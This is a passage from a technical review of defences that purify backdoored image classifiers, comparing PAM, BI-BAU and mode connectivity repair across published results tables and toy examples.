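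Fine-tuning on unfamiliar images can also help remove a backdoor. Clean images that the model had already seen in training preserved accuracy best, but plain fine-tuning on them worked poorly against the Blended attack, and unseen images worked better. Wei, Yang and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar data moves the weights further from the backdoored model. This explanation agrees with the D3 results, but the movement is uncontrolled and can erase useful knowledge along with the backdoor.

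One proposed way to limit the damage is to adjust each outside image slightly until the backdoored model classifies it more confidently as its correct class, then fine-tune on the adjusted images. With the ImageNet photographs, this raised accuracy after plain fine-tuning from 76.4% to 85.1%, and after FT-SAM from 79.7% to 87.0%. With FT-SAM, the attack success rate also rose, from 0.8% to 1.3%, perhaps because images that the model already classifies more confidently change the weights less.

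Good synthetic data may need no such adjustment. Wei, Liu and Zha ran D3 on 2,500 generated images that closely resemble CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy was within half a point of its value with real images for all three attacks they tried. D3's limit on the clean loss protects accuracy only on images like those used for purification, so a defender needs a separate test set from the model's actual use to measure how much the move has reduced accuracy.

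## Path-Aware Minimization

Min and colleagues designed Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) to target the backdoor directly, which fine-tuning on clean images alone can't do. PAM fine-tunes on images with an imitation of the trigger and takes each gradient at a point shifted back towards the backdoored model.

### Reconstructing the trigger

PAM gets its imitation trigger from BTI-DBF, which treats the network as two parts. The earlier layers $g$ turn an image $x$ into features, and the last layers $f_L$ turn the features into a class. *BAN* (2024), a paper on backdoor detection, describes how BTI-DBF first searches for a mask $m$ over the features that minimises

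$$L\big(f_L(g(x)\odot m),\,y\big) \;-\; L\big(f_L(g(x)\odot(1-m)),\,y\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct class and $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. The first term is small if the features inside the mask are enough for the right answer, and the second lowers the total if the features outside it give a wrong one. BTI-DBF treats the features outside the mask as the backdoor's. It then trains a generator, a second network that alters clean images so that their benign features stay close to the originals while the suspected backdoor features change a lot. The defender knows the correct labels of the altered images because they began as clean ones.

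The search for a mask can fail because nothing in the formula limits the mask's size. *BAN* warns that the mask can end up as all ones, which classes every feature as benign. Reconstruction quality also depends on the attack. *REFINE* (2025) reports that BTI-DBF recovers the BadNets patch well, but that its reconstruction of the Blended trigger differs greatly from the real one.

### The training step

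PAM trains on the reconstructed images, with their correct labels, and on ordinary clean images. It starts with the weights $W$ equal to the backdoored weights $W_0$ and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch from the two kinds of images.
2. Compute $W_d = W_0 - W$, which points from the current weights back to the backdoored ones.
3. Form a shifted model $\tilde W = W + \rho\,W_d/\lVert W_d\rVert$, a distance $\rho$ back along that line.
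4. Compute the gradient of the loss on the batch at $\tilde W$.
5. Apply this gradient to $W$, not to $\tilde W$, and discard $\tilde W$.

The direction in step 3 is undefined the first time, because $W$ and $W_0$ coincide and the formula divides zero by zero. The pseudocode doesn't address this, and Min and colleagues answered "No" to the conference checklist's question about open access to their code, so it is unclear how they handled the first step. A common fix would be to add a tiny constant to the denominator, which would make the first shift zero and the first step ordinary fine-tuning. Another option would be to start from a model that BTI-DBF has already purified. That would fit the paper's introduction, where PAM "updates the purified model", but not the pseudocode.

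For the next few steps, until the model has moved a distance $\rho$ from the backdoored one, PAM takes its gradients at points beyond the backdoored model, not between the two models as the paper describes. If the current model is a distance $D$ from the backdoored one, the shifted model lies at $t = 1 - \rho/D$ on the line between them. With $\rho = 0.5$, that is $t = 0.75$ when $D = 2$ but $t = -4$ when $D = 0.1$. This may do little harm, since the backdoor probably works at those points too and the gradient still opposes it.

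Once training converges, the loss is low at the shifted point. If the reconstructed trigger is accurate, the backdoor is then inactive both in the finished model and at a distance $\rho$ from it towards the backdoored model, so PAM in effect trains for a safety margin along the backdoor-connected path.

### The shift in the two-weight classifier

In the two-weight classifier, a triggered negative input has the score $s = w_b - 2$. With its correct label, its logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{s})$, and the slope of that loss with respect to the trigger weight is

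$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

At $w_b = 1.5$, where the backdoor has just stopped working, the slope is 0.38. With $\rho = 2$, PAM instead uses the slope at $w_b = 3.5$, where the backdoor still works and the slope is 0.82. It therefore lowers the trigger weight in that step by more than twice as much as it would using the slope at $w_b = 1.5$.

The shift also changes where training ends. Suppose the defender uses equal numbers of correctly labeled triggered inputs from both classes, while clean examples keep $w_c$ at 2. Ordinary training settles at $w_b = 0$, where the gradients from the two classes cancel. In PAM, the gradients cancel at the shifted point instead, so the shifted point settles at $w_b = 0$ and the model itself at $w_b = -2$. With the same retraining as before, an attacker needs about 50 steps to restore the backdoor from $w_b = -2$, compared with 29 from $w_b = 0$.

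But at $w_b = -2$, a positive input with the trigger scores exactly zero, on the decision boundary. A larger $\rho$ would push such inputs into the negative class, as in the strongly purified classifier. Min and colleagues don't report robust accuracy, which would show whether PAM overshoots in the same way in deep networks.

### How PAM differs from sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation, which FT-SAM uses, shifts the weights uphill along the current batch's gradient, so each step needs two gradient computations. PAM needs only one because it gets its direction from the difference between the current and backdoored weights, but it has to store the backdoored weights and reconstruct the trigger.

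The two rules are closely related. In plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, $W_0 - W$ is the learning rate times the sum of all the gradients applied so far. If PAM's first step is ordinary fine-tuning, its second shift is the same as the one the basic form of sharpness-aware minimisation would use for the first batch. As training continues, differences between the batches' gradients partly cancel in the sum, while their shared direction accumulates. PAM therefore shifts the weights along the overall direction they have moved during training, whereas sharpness-aware minimisation shifts them along the steepest direction for one batch.

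Min and colleagues tested whether this difference matters by combining BTI-DBF's reconstructed images with sharpness-aware minimisation. After retuning, the four backdoors in ResNet-18 had attack success rates of 92% to 100%, compared with at most 8.3% for PAM. The combination may have been poorly tuned, which makes the comparison less decisive. Even before retuning, the combination left the Blended attack at 42.5%, although BTI-DBF alone had reduced that to zero. The paper doesn't give the settings used for the combination.

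### Results beside exact purification

The table shows averages, in percent, over the attacks at 5% poisoning. Each pair of attack success rates shows the values before and after retuning.

| Network and data | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Clean accuracy, exact purification | Clean accuracy, PAM | Attack success, exact purification | Attack success, PAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.57 | 93.52 | 92.68 | 1.34 → 2.22 | 2.24 → 4.55 |
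| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.14 | 92.42 | 92.38 | 0.74 → 3.25 | 1.23 → 4.97 |
| DenseNet-161, CIFAR-10 | 89.60 | 88.34 | 87.76 | 1.50 → 2.18 | 1.43 → 4.52 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.83 | 76.78 | 75.56 | 0.04 → 0.50 | 0.21 → 0.95 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 73.10 | 70.75 | 68.23 | 0.01 → 0.88 | 1.56 → 7.48 |

(For exact purification before retuning, the paper prints averages of 0.43 on CIFAR-100 and 0.13 on Tiny-ImageNet, which are about ten times too high for its own per-attack figures. The table above uses the recomputed values.)

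PAM comes close to exact purification without access to the real trigger, which none of the five ordinary methods managed. For BadNet on ResNet-18, the attack success rate after retuning was 3.9% with PAM and 100% with BTI-DBF, which uses the same kind of reconstructed images.

The paper's summary is more favourable than its tables. It reports an average attack success rate "lower than 4.5%" across the three datasets after retuning, but the Tiny-ImageNet average is 7.48%. The claim holds only for the average over all three datasets, which is 4.3% for the ResNet-18 rows. The summary also reports that clean accuracy fell by only about two points, but it fell by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 on Tiny-ImageNet.

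PAM probably left some of the backdoor behind too, though it removed most of the weakness. After retuning, SSBA's attack success rate was 14.2% on ResNet-50 and 14.3% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 69% and 77% for BTI-DBF's models and about 3% for models that never had a backdoor.

PAM trains directly for a low loss at a point further back on the line, so we would largely expect a favourable curve if the training worked. The similarity between PAM's paths and those of exact purification therefore adds less support for Min and colleagues' explanation than they suggest. It does show that the margin obtained with the reconstructed trigger also holds for the real one. The retuning results are better evidence that such a margin is useful.

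### Varying the step length

The experiment closest to an intervention on path position varies $\rho$ and keeps the rest of the procedure the same. Min and colleagues report that a larger $\rho$ keeps backdoor error high over more of the line. For the Blended attack on ResNet-18, they also retuned the resulting models:

| $\rho$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success before retuning (%) | Attack success after retuning (%) |
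|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.03 | 6.33 | 33.29 |
| 0.3 | 93.64 | 2.07 | 10.06 |
| 0.5 | 93.34 | 1.67 | 2.69 |
| 0.7 | 92.12 | 0.50 | 2.62 |
| 0.9 | 91.99 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The attack success rate after retuning falls with every increase in $\rho$. BTI-DBF, which resembles PAM with $\rho = 0$, reached 99.8% on this attack. With $\rho$ at 0.5 or above, PAM's models were harder to backdoor than a model that had never had a backdoor, which reached 8.1%. The two-weight classifier predicts this, because PAM makes the classifier's trigger weight negative.

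This supports the deviation explanation more strongly than the comparison between exact purification and the other methods does, because these models differ only in $\rho$. But besides changing the model's position on the path, a larger $\rho$ makes many of the gradients larger, so the model may move further in every direction and change more of its features. Testing shifts of the same length in random directions would show whether the direction towards the backdoored model matters. The retuning figures also cover only one attack, with a single triggered image in the retuning set.

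A defender has to choose $\rho$ without seeing the last two columns. Min and colleagues suggest monitoring clean accuracy on held-out images and keeping it above a threshold such as 92%. For the Blended attack, this rule would allow any tested value up to 0.7. In their main experiments on CIFAR-10, they used 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and 0.9 for BadNet and LC. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't match $\rho$ to it, so those results may be somewhat better than PAM would achieve with one setting for every attack. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet they used 0.4 throughout.

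### The 2026 re-test

PAM did much worse in Zhu and colleagues' 2026 re-test with ten attacks. Its average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 12.9% before retuning to 45.18% afterwards. That was still the lowest average of the five existing practical methods, but far above the 10.0% of idealised unlearning, which uses the real trigger. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with BI-BAU, the method Zhu and colleagues propose instead, in the last column.

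| Attack | PAM, before retuning | PAM, after | Idealised unlearning, after | BI-BAU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.0 | 58.1 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| Blended | 0.4 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 |
| WaNet | 20.3 | 19.4 | 0.1 | 12.8 |
| IAD | 8.3 | 9.6 | 0.8 | 7.0 |
| ISSBA | 5.8 | 1.9 | 26.1 | 7.0 |
| Refool | 6.7 | 82.5 | 70.8 | 11.6 |
| SIG | 4.0 | 69.6 | 0.0 | 33.8 |
| Narcissus | 0.0 | 72.7 | 2.6 | 20.9 |
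| Adap-Blend | 54.7 | 72.5 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| Adap-Patch | 28.4 | 45.6 | 0.0 | 19.0 |

Zhu and colleagues blame the reconstructed trigger. In most attacks, the weight changes that teach a network the backdoor are nearly at right angles to those that teach it the ordinary task, so the two kinds of features are largely separate. In Refool, SIG and Narcissus, the features overlap. BTI-DBF looks for a mask that divides benign features from backdoor features, which no mask can do cleanly if the same features serve both purposes. PAM then builds its safety margin against a reconstruction that misses part of the real trigger.

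*Checkerboard* (2026) provides independent evidence for the claim about BTI-DBF. It describes an attack that adds a faint pattern across the whole image, overlapping with the ordinary content. When BTI-DBF tried to reconstruct this trigger, the network's predictions for the resulting images were spread about evenly over the classes, which means the reconstruction did not activate any backdoor.

The diagnosis also fits the SIG and Narcissus results. Training on the real triggers kept both attack success rates below 3% after retuning, so a better reconstruction might have closed most of the gap. The diagnosis doesn't fully explain the Refool result, where the attack success rate was 70.8% even after training on the real trigger.

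BadNets doesn't fit at all. The paper's text lists it among the attacks against which PAM has "strong post-purification robustness", but the table gives 58.1%. According to *REFINE*, BTI-DBF reconstructs the BadNets patch well, yet PAM did better on Blended, whose trigger BTI-DBF reconstructs badly. With the same network and poisoning rate, Min and colleagues measured only 1.5% for BadNets after retuning.

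One possible reason for the gap is the choice of $\rho$, which Zhu and colleagues don't report for PAM. Their PAM models lost an average of 7.2 points of clean accuracy, compared with 1.9 in the original ResNet-18 experiments at 5% poisoning, but were still less resistant to retuning. In the original experiments, a loss of accuracy came with greater robustness. The retuning sets were also made up differently, which may have contributed to the gap.

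The attacks that PAM fails against vary by dataset. Its average after retuning was 64.6% on Tiny-ImageNet and 31.9% on the German traffic signs. WaNet reached 97.8% on Tiny-ImageNet and zero on the traffic signs, while BadNets stayed below 2% on both. Refool and SIG exceeded 50% on all three datasets, so overlapping features seem to be a persistent weakness. Zhu and colleagues did not trace the paths of these models, so the failures are not clear evidence for or against the deviation explanation.

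### BI-BAU and the direction of the backdoor

BI-BAU, short for Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning, does without a trigger generator. Zhu and colleagues start from an approximation in which a network's output changes linearly with its weights. Let $W_c$ be the weights of a clean model, $W_0$ those of the backdoored model and $W$ those of the purified one. For an input $x$, the purified model's output then differs from the clean model's by

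$$\nabla f(x)\cdot\big[(W - W_0) + (W_0 - W_c)\big].$$

Complete unlearning requires this to be zero for both clean and triggered inputs. One solution is for purification to exactly reverse the weight change that planted the backdoor. This leads to an alignment condition on the examples used for unlearning. Each example's gradient should be parallel to $W_0 - W_c$, the direction from the clean weights to the backdoored ones, and perpendicular to the direction in which the network learned the ordinary task.

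They call this a necessary condition, but the derivation shows only that it is sufficient under their approximation. The product is also zero if the remaining difference in weights is at right angles to the gradients of the inputs. A network could therefore match the clean model on all these inputs without returning to its weights.

The defender has no clean model, so BI-BAU substitutes the current weights for $W_c$. The direction becomes $W_0 - W$, which is the one that PAM steps along. PAM uses it to shift the weights, while BI-BAU uses the final layer's part of it to choose altered images. In that layer, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is just the vector of features $z(x)$, so BI-BAU looks for a change $\delta$ to each image that makes

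$$\big\langle z(x+\delta) - z(x),\; w_0 - w\big\rangle$$

large, where $w_0$ and $w$ are the final-layer weights of the two models. The altered image should also mislead the original backdoored model while the current model still recognises its true class. A further term limits how far the change in features overlaps with the image's ordinary features.

BI-BAU then trains on clean images and on the altered images with their correct labels. One penalty discourages changes to weights that matter for clean images. Another shrinks as the weights that matter for the altered images move away from their values in the backdoored model, so BI-BAU also rewards a form of distance from that model.

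On CIFAR-10, the version that doesn't need to know the attacker's class averaged 12.48% after retuning. In an ablation on four of the attacks, plain adversarial training averaged 65.7% after retuning, and adding the alignment term and the reward for distance lowered this to 6.8%. Because the researchers added the two together, the experiment doesn't show which matters more. Clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 80.8%, and the terms that protect ordinary features raised it to 84.2%.

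The method still lowers clean accuracy considerably. In the ten-attack test, the average fell from 90.3% to 84.2%, about one point better than PAM. Zhu and colleagues consider this hard to avoid when clean and backdoor features overlap, because training against the backdoor then also disturbs the ordinary task. They tested this with versions of Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch modified to bring the two kinds of features closer together. After retuning, BI-BAU kept the average attack success rate at 7.7%, but clean accuracy dropped by 17.6 points to about 75%.

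BI-BAU's settings also depended on the attack. For the overlapping attacks, Zhu and colleagues used a higher learning rate, weaker protection for clean accuracy and a looser limit on overlap with ordinary features. A defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't choose these settings in advance. Even with these settings, the average on Tiny-ImageNet was 31.9% after retuning, and the SIG backdoor returned to 96.7%.

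## Repairing a model by training a curve between two models

PAM and BI-BAU both train on altered images that are meant to act like triggered ones, so they work less well when the imitation is poor. Mode connectivity repair (MCR), which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2020, requires a second trained model and a small set of clean images, but no imitation of the trigger. The defender trains a curve between the two models and uses a model from partway along it, which can be free of the backdoor even when both original models have it.

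### The procedure

1. Take two trained networks of the same design, either or both of which may have a backdoor, and fix their weights as the ends $w_1$ and $w_2$ of a Bezier curve.
2. Set the curve's middle weights, $\theta$, to a starting value, usually the midpoint of $w_1$ and $w_2$.
3. Train $\theta$ in the usual way, by lowering the loss at random values of $t$, but use only clean images.
4. Choose a value of $t$, keep the network at that point and discard the rest.

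Choosing $t$ means balancing clean accuracy against removal of the backdoor. Clean accuracy tends to be lowest near the middle of the curve. When Zhao and colleagues joined two VGG networks without backdoors, accuracy fell by up to 10 percentage points with 1,000 clean images and up to 5 with 2,500. A point near one end keeps more accuracy, but the backdoor may still work there, and a defender without the trigger can't check. Zhao and colleagues report results at $t = 0.1$, 0.2 or 0.7, depending on the network and dataset, and give no rule for choosing $t$.

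### Why the backdoor can fail between two backdoored models

The training in step 3 constrains only how the networks on the curve classify clean images. Nothing in it preserves or removes the response to the trigger, so the effect on the backdoor depends on how the models at the two ends implement it.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the trigger's effect is the product of three equal weights, one in each of three layers. The product is 6, and the backdoor works when it exceeds 2. Two separately trained networks might pass the trigger's signal through different neurons. On the straight line between them, the weights of one chain shrink in proportion to $1-t$ while those of the other grow in proportion to $t$, so the total effect is

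$$6\left[(1-t)^3 + t^3\right].$$

This is below 2 for every $t$ between one third and two thirds, so the backdoor fails there even though it works at both ends.

The network's ability to classify ordinary images weakens in the same way, which is one reason straight lines between separately trained networks have such high error. Training $\theta$ on clean images rebuilds that ability but not the trigger's chains, because clean images send no signal through them, so the chains' weights get no gradient. Longer chains fail sooner. With 16 layers, as in VGG, the effect at $t = 0.1$ would be about $6 \times 0.9^{16}$, or 1.1. Real networks mix and rescale their signals, so this example only illustrates how clean training can restore one behaviour and not another.

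If the two ends are a model and a slightly fine-tuned copy of it, the trigger's signal passes through the same neurons in both, with nearly the same weights. The trigger's effect then stays near 6 along the whole line, and training on clean data does not penalize it.

A defender who had triggered images could constrain the model's behaviour on both clean and triggered inputs. For unlearning, Cheng and Amiri similarly look for curves along which loss stays low on the data to keep and high on the data to forget. MCR can impose only the first condition.

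### The 2020 experiments

Besides the VGG networks on CIFAR-10 with a corner-patch backdoor, Zhao and colleagues tested ResNets and a second dataset, SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They took the clean images for training the curve from the test set, so neither network had been trained on them, and measured the results on 5,000 other test images. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate, in percent, for MCR and two of the baselines.

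| Network and data | Clean images | MCR | Fine-tuning | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 88 / 1.1 | 84 / 1.5 | 88 / 43 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 63 / 2.5 | 46 / 2.8 | 81 / 82 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 250 | 77 / 2.3 | 83 / 20 | 79 / 86 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 250 | 89 / 4.3 | 89 / 63 | 91 / 92 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 50 | 82 / 16 | 76 / 60 | 89 / 94 |

With VGG on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning removed the backdoor about as well as MCR did, but MCR gave higher clean accuracy. With ResNet on SVHN, the two methods had the same clean accuracy at 250 images, but fine-tuning left the backdoor in place. With ResNet on CIFAR-10, MCR removed much more of the backdoor than fine-tuning did but lost more accuracy. Pruning is a weak baseline here because Zhao and colleagues used a version designed to make networks smaller. Training a new network on the clean images alone gave only 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10,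 even with 2,500 images.

The networks on the curve also classified triggered images well. Away from the ends, their error on these images, measured against the correct labels, followed a similar pattern to their error on clean images, so MCR had not just diverted triggered images to another wrong class. MCR also worked when one end model was trained on data with 30% poisoned images and the other on data with 10%.

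Zhao and colleagues added random noise to the weights of the backdoored networks to test whether any change of weights would repair them. For one of the VGG networks on CIFAR-10, the noisy versions averaged 21% clean accuracy and a 97% attack success rate, so random noise alone is unlikely to produce a repaired model. But the noise was, on average, as long as the distance between the two end models, and the network at $t = 0.1$ has probably moved much less than that from the nearer one. A fairer control would add noise as long as MCR's move and then fine-tune on the same clean images.

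Zhao and colleagues also compared input gradients, which describe how the loss responds to small changes in an image's pixels. The gradients of a network on the curve were more similar to those of the networks at its ends for clean images than for triggered ones. They offer this as an explanation of why networks on the curve keep clean accuracy and lose the backdoor. It is closer to a restatement of that result, because a network that has stopped responding to the trigger should have different gradients on triggered images.

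They also report that MCR withstands an attacker who knows about the defence and prepares both models accordingly. With 2,500 clean images, the network at $t = 0.27$ had 90% clean accuracy and a 3.8% attack success rate. Fine-tuning did almost as well, with 88% and 4.1%. The attack shortened the repaired part of the curve to roughly $t = 0.25$ to $0.75$, so a defender who chose the network at $t = 0.1$, as in the main VGG experiment, might well have kept the backdoor.

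Zhao and colleagues did not retune their repaired models to see whether the backdoor returned. At $t = 0.1$, a network on the curve is 81% $w_1$, 18% $\theta$ and 1% $w_2$. If Min and colleagues are right that models close to the backdoored one regain the backdoor easily, a model this close to the backdoored $w_1$ may do so too, despite its low attack success rate.

### When the defender has one model

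A defender usually receives a single model. Training a second one from scratch requires the full training set, and a defender with a trustworthy copy of that set could train a clean model and would not need MCR.

For this case, Zhao and colleagues propose fine-tuning the suspicious model on clean data and using the result as the other end of the curve. *DECK*, a 2022 paper on hardening models against backdoors, uses this form of MCR in its comparisons. Zhao and colleagues' own test of the variant provides little evidence of its value, though. They fine-tuned a VGG network on 2,000 images for 100 epochs, after which the backdoor no longer worked, so only the model at the start of the curve had a working backdoor. With a curve trained on 250 images, backdoor error reached 100% at $t = 0.25$, but clean accuracy there was lower than at the fine-tuned end, so the defender would have done better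 to keep the fine-tuned model.

The variant would be useful if it removed backdoors that fine-tuning leaves in place. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, tested this with six attacks, five on CIFAR-10 and one on German traffic signs. They gave the defender 5% of the clean training data and compared two choices of endpoints: the backdoored model and its fine-tuned copy, or the backdoored model at both ends.

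Using the same model twice sounds pointless, but the curve can still leave it. With $w_1 = w_2 = w$, the Bezier formula reduces to

$$\phi_\theta(t) = w + 2t(1-t)\,(\theta - w),$$

a straight line that runs from $w$ halfway to $\theta$ and back again. Training lowers the clean loss at random points on this line. MCR with identical ends is therefore a form of fine-tuning that starts from the backdoored model and keeps only part of the resulting change, 42% of it at $t = 0.3$.

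MCR left a higher attack success rate with the fine-tuned copy than with the duplicate for all six attacks, averaging 31.8% compared with 25.6%. Fine-tuning alone averaged 37.4%, so MCR helped somewhat overall. But MCR did worse than fine-tuning alone on the Blended attack. Fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate to 36.6%, while MCR left it at 64.3% with the duplicate and 70.7% with the fine-tuned copy.

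### The 2025 re-test

Peng and colleagues tested the one-model variant on a wider range of attacks, as a baseline for their method, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC). They used PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, gave the defender 5% of the clean training data, trained each curve for 200 epochs and kept the network at $t = 0.4$. The table shows attack success rates in percent, before and after MCR, at two poisoning rates.

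| Attack | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88.7 → 7.6 | 93.9 → 2.0 |
| Blended | 99.6 → 99.0 | 99.8 → 97.9 |
| SSBA | 94.9 → 92.1 | 97.1 → 88.5 |
| WaNet | 85.5 → 20.8 | 96.9 → 0.7 |
| LC | 98.3 → 99.9 | 99.7 → 12.8 |
| SIG | 95.1 → 95.8 | 97.4 → 1.3 |

MCR barely reduced clean accuracy. For Blended and SSBA at 5% poisoning, clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, but the backdoors remained almost intact. MCR's success against BadNets also didn't carry over to other networks. After repair at 5% poisoning, the BadNets backdoor still worked 55.2% of the time in VGG-19 and 70.2% of the time in Inception-v3. On a 100-class version of ImageNet with 0.5% of the images poisoned, the backdoor still worked 99.7% of the time.

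Peng and colleagues attribute the failures to endpoints that share a basin. For SSBA, they plotted the loss on poisoned images around the curve and found that it stayed low along the whole curve. The relevant basin is in the backdoor loss, not the clean loss. If the backdoor works in both models and throughout the region between them, it also works in every model on a curve that stays in that region.

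The training procedure makes such a curve likely. Peng and colleagues start $\theta$ at the midpoint, so the curve is initially the straight line between the ends. Clean loss is probably already low along the line between a model and its lightly fine-tuned copy, so the gradients are small and $\theta$ moves little. By contrast, the line between separately trained networks crosses a region of high clean loss, and $\theta$ has to move a long way for the curve to avoid it.

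This account fits the D3 experiments, where fine-tuning left the backdoor loss flat for SSBA and WaNet but not for BadNets. MCR similarly succeeded against BadNets and failed against SSBA, but its results against WaNet were in between.

The results for LC and SIG at 10% poisoning also suggest that movement is the important factor. These attacks put the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, and each class is exactly 10% of CIFAR-10. The backdoored model had therefore never trained on an ordinary image of that class, and its clean accuracy was only about 84%. This left MCR a substantial error to correct using clean images. Accuracy rose to 90%, and the backdoors mostly disappeared. At 5% poisoning, the models already had 93% clean accuracy, and both backdoors remained.

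### What else differs between the studies

The 2020 experiments and the re-test differ in several ways, including their endpoints, but perhaps the most important difference is the choice of attack. Zhao and colleagues tested only a corner patch, and MCR worked against a similar patch in the re-test on the same dataset. The 2020 results don't show how MCR would perform against Blended or SSBA, even with two separately trained networks.

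The kind of clean data might explain the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues used images that were new to the models, while Peng and colleagues drew theirs from the training set, so the models had probably fitted many of them already. Wei, Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed a Blended backdoor better with unseen images than with images from training. The quantity of data can't explain the disagreement, since 5% of CIFAR-10's training set is 2,500 images, the largest number that Zhao and colleagues used. The choice of $t$ probably doesn't explain it either, because $t = 0.4$ is farther from the ends of the curve than most of the values used in 2020 and should have favoured removal.

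Wu and Wang (2021) re-tested MCR in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, the paper that introduced ANP, and their results complicate the earlier findings. They ran MCR with ResNet-18 on clean images held out from training. They describe MCR as joining two backdoored models but don't specify how they obtained the second one. The table compares results for the Blended attack on CIFAR-10. All three groups mixed in the trigger at a ratio of 0.2 but used different patterns.

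| Study | Other endpoint | Clean images | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Attack success after MCR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Fine-tuned copy | 2,500 | 0.4 | 99.0 |
| Li and colleagues | Fine-tuned copy | 2,500 | 4.4 | 70.7 |
| Li and colleagues | Same model | 2,500 | 4.6 | 64.3 |
| Wu and Wang | Not specified | 5,000 | 5.4 | 10.6 |
| Wu and Wang | Not specified | 500 | 6.6 | 13.6 |

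The backdoor weakened most in the experiments where clean accuracy fell most, which suggests that the models moved further in those runs. A model may not need a curve to move that far. When Wu and Wang doubled the learning rate of plain fine-tuning on 500 images, the Blended attack success rate fell from 47.2% to 10.2%, with 89.0% clean accuracy. MCR had a 13.6% attack success rate and 88.3% clean accuracy, and took about three times as long to run.

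Training the two endpoints separately does not guarantee success either. *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (2022) describes a backdoor that makes a network lose track of an object in a video. The researchers trained a second backdoored tracker from a different random start, joined the two with a curve and kept the network at $t = 0.5$. With 5% or 10% of the clean data, its precision was 82% to 84% on ordinary videos but only 17% to 22% on videos with the trigger, so the backdoor still worked.

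None of these studies isolates the effect of the endpoints. Li and colleagues come closest, but both endpoints they chose are probably in the original model's basin. A direct test would repair one Blended or SSBA model twice with the same clean images, training settings and $t$, using its fine-tuned copy as the other endpoint in one repair and a separately trained backdoored network in the other. It should also measure how far each repaired model has moved and include a fine-tuned model that has moved equally far. If the separate endpoint still gave a lower attack success rate at the same clean accuracy, the advantage would come from where the curve takes the model, not just how far.

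## Leaving the basin by reordering neurons

MCR seems to work best when its endpoints lie in different basins, but a defender usually has only one model. Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), a method from Peng and colleagues, makes the second endpoint by reordering that model's neurons, then trains curves on clean data. It does not need to imitate the trigger.

### Two neurons that swap places

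Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function the network computes. Researchers call this permutation invariance.

One can rebuild the two-weight classifier with a hidden layer of two neurons, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Neuron 1 receives the clean feature $x$, neuron 2 receives the trigger feature $z$, and the score is

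$$s = 4\max(0,x) + 6\max(0,z) - 2.$$

In the swapped copy, neuron 1 receives $z$ and has an outgoing weight of 6, while neuron 2 receives $x$ and has an outgoing weight of 4. The score is the same as before. Averaging the two copies weight by weight, however, produces two identical neurons. Each receives half of $x$ and half of $z$ and has an outgoing weight of 5, so the midpoint computes a different function:

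$$s = 10\max\!\left(0,\tfrac{x+z}{2}\right) - 2.$$

| Input | Score in either copy | Score at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2 | 3 |
| Negative | −2 | −2 |
| Positive with trigger | 8 | 8 |
| Negative with trigger | 4 | −2 |

The midpoint still classifies ordinary inputs correctly, but the backdoor no longer works. In a triggered negative input, $x=-1$ and $z=1$ now enter the same neuron and cancel. On the straight line between the copies, the backdoor fails from about $t=0.31$ to $t=0.69$.

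Removing the backdoor is easier in this example than in a real network. Mixing hundreds of unrelated neurons in every layer usually ruins ordinary classification too, so the networks between the copies need training. Even in this example, the backdoor isn't entirely gone at the midpoint. If the attacker doubles the trigger's strength to $z=2$, the triggered negative input scores 3 and the backdoor works again.

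### Reordering and matching whole layers

In a deeper network, a permutation matrix $P_l$ describes the new order of the neurons in layer $l$. It contains a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The reordered network has the weights and biases

$$W_l' = P_l\,W_l\,P_{l-1}^{\top}, \qquad b_l' = P_l\,b_l.$$

Each row of $W_l$ holds the incoming weights of one neuron, so multiplying by $P_l$ on the left puts the neurons in their new order. Multiplying by $P_{l-1}^{\top}$ on the right rearranges the columns to match the new order of the previous layer. The network's outputs stay the same because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. The inputs and the final classes keep their order, so $P_0$ and the last layer's permutation are identity matrices.

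In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) wanted to find the order of neurons that brings two separately trained networks into the same basin. They counted about $10^{35160}$ possible orders for VGG-16.

To match layer $l$ of networks A and B, one runs the same $n$ images through both and records the activations, $x_{i,l}^A$ and $x_{i,l}^B$ for image $i$. The best order solves

$$\min_{P_l}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|x_{i,l}^A - P_l\,x_{i,l}^B\big\|^2.$$

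Reordering a list of numbers doesn't change the sum of their squares, so only the products of matched activations matter. For a layer of 512 neurons, these products give a 512 × 512 table of similarities between the neurons of A and those of B. The goal is to choose one entry from each row and column so that their total is as large as possible. There are around $10^{1166}$ possible orders, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in time that grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

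Matching neurons by their activations treats each layer separately. Matching them by their weights is harder because each layer's order affects its neighbours, and Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best overall match is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers. Matching activations also needs little data. Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, got the same order from 2,500 images as from 10,000 for networks trained on CIFAR-100.

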